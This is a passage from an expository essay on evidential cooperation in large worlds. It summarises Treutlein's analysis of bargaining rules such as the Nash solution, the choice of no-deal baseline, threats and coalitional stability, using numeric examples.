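| Share the song-lovers spend on oceans | Ocean-lovers' result, compared with no trade | Song-lovers' result, compared with no trade |
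|---|---|---|
| 50% | +41% | +41% |
| 20% | +15% | +60% |
| 5% | −7% | +68% |
| 0% | −29% | +71% |

In the second row, a common set of weights could have given both sides only 1.3% more. But the ocean-lovers have lost most of their gain, and they would do better not to trade if the song-lovers spend less than about 9% on oceans.

Choosing common weights is difficult because there is no natural scale for comparing oceans with songs. Oesterheld suggested adjusting each agent's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, then adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no deal. In his example, the first player can do the usual favour, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the second player's by 3. The second player has no favour to offer, and its only alternative act would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 3. Both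 players' values already vary equally, so under the rule the first player does the favour and gets nothing for it. Treutlein thinks a rational player would not take part.

He prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the no-deal outcome. It doesn't require comparing the value of oceans with the value of songs, because changing the units of one side's gains multiplies every product by the same number and so doesn't change which deal is best.

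One of his examples has two players, Alice with 10 units of resources and Bob with 5. Every unit that either player spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, so *s* units from one player are worth √(2*s*) to Bob. If they each spend everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.85.

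The best-known alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of what it would gain if everyone served only that player's values. Here, each player would spend about 2.02 on Bob's values. If Alice followed the Nash solution and Bob followed Kalai–Smorodinsky, she would get about 11.1 and he about 3.9, so both would still be better off than with no deal. Agents who use different reasonable rules may therefore do well enough, at least when the rules lead to similar deals.

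Treutlein rejects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution partly because it doesn't account for how many agents share the same values. If three agents divide a gain of 1 and two of them want the same thing, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that thing half of the gain, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds. He also thinks the Nash solution is more likely to be a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Several sets of axioms lead to it, as do several models of how bargaining proceeds. He adds that Google Scholar searches find more than ten times as many papers about it, but concedes that Nash is more famous and published first.

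The papers all come from one civilisation, so they are weak evidence about what other civilisations would find. Treutlein admits that the argument from axioms is informal too. It assumes that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds them, similar agents will do so too and find the same ones. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility. His equilibrium concept cannot help agents choose between compromises that benefit all the types, because it allows all of them.

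Agents who agree on the payoffs may also have to agree on who does what. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players aim for a payoff of 1 each, which several pairs of acts would achieve. If they choose acts from different pairs, one can get 2.5 and the other −0.5. He expects such cases to be rare, since both players must be able to exchange one value for the other at exactly the same constant rate.

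### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution measures gains relative to the no-deal outcome, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens when talks fail. ECL involves no talks, so it is unclear what the no-deal outcome should be.

Although it is natural to assume that each agent would serve its own values if there were no deal, a player in ordinary bargaining can improve its position by threatening to do something worse. In an example from Treutlein, Rose and Bill get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. Bill also has a third act, which gives him 2 and Rose −3 if she defects. If no deal means mutual defection, the Nash solution gives each of them 4. If no deal means that Bill carries out his threat, the Nash solution gives Bill 4.75 and Rose 2.5, less than the 3 she would get from mutual defection.

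Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, because nobody makes any, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Yet he proves that the deal based on threats satisfies his equilibrium concept. If agents imagine how a negotiation would go and act on the result, they may imagine the threats as well. He leaves open whether threats should matter. For the ocean-lovers, the answer affects both how much to spend on songs and whether to take part at all, because the same compromise can be a gain relative to one starting point and a loss relative to another.

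### Groups that do better alone

A compromise among many agents can also fail because some of them would do better in a smaller group. Treutlein calls a compromise *coalitionally stable* if no group can make all its members better off by leaving.

In one of his examples, three players get 3 each if they all serve their own values. Players 1 and 2 can help each other efficiently, and they get 5 each if they cooperate as a pair. They can also produce a great deal for player 3, who can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, though player 3 does nothing for the others. Players 1 and 2 would therefore do better cooperating only with each other.

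This is a problem for Oesterheld's advice to help responsive agents, even those that can do nothing in return. Players 1 and 2 can each reason that the other will see the advantage of dropping player 3, and if their decisions are correlated, both will drop it.

Favours that pass around a circle are safer. If three civilisations each help the next at the standard payoffs, each gains 2. No pair can do better by leaving, because only one member of any pair can help the other. An agent can thus keep its place in a compromise by being useful to some member of the group.

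Treutlein proves that when values are additive, a stable outcome always exists, even if the outsiders form groups of their own, as long as they do not make threats. But a stable compromise cannot always leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without cooperation. In another example, players 1, 2 and 3 get 5, 5 and 15 if they all serve their own values, because player 3 benefits from what the others do for themselves. One compromise would give them 6, 6 and 17. But players 1 and 2 also share a goal that player 3 does not care about. If they pursue it together, they get 8 each and player 3 drops to 5. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each while giving player 3 at least 15, so no stable compromise leaves all three as well off as without cooperation.

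Player 3 therefore cannot assume it is entitled to 15. Treutlein suggests measuring each player's gains against the most it could secure if the others formed whatever groups were worst for it but made no threats. In this example, that baseline is 5 for all three players. He does not settle how to choose among the stable outcomes that remain, or whether any exist when agents' values are not additive.
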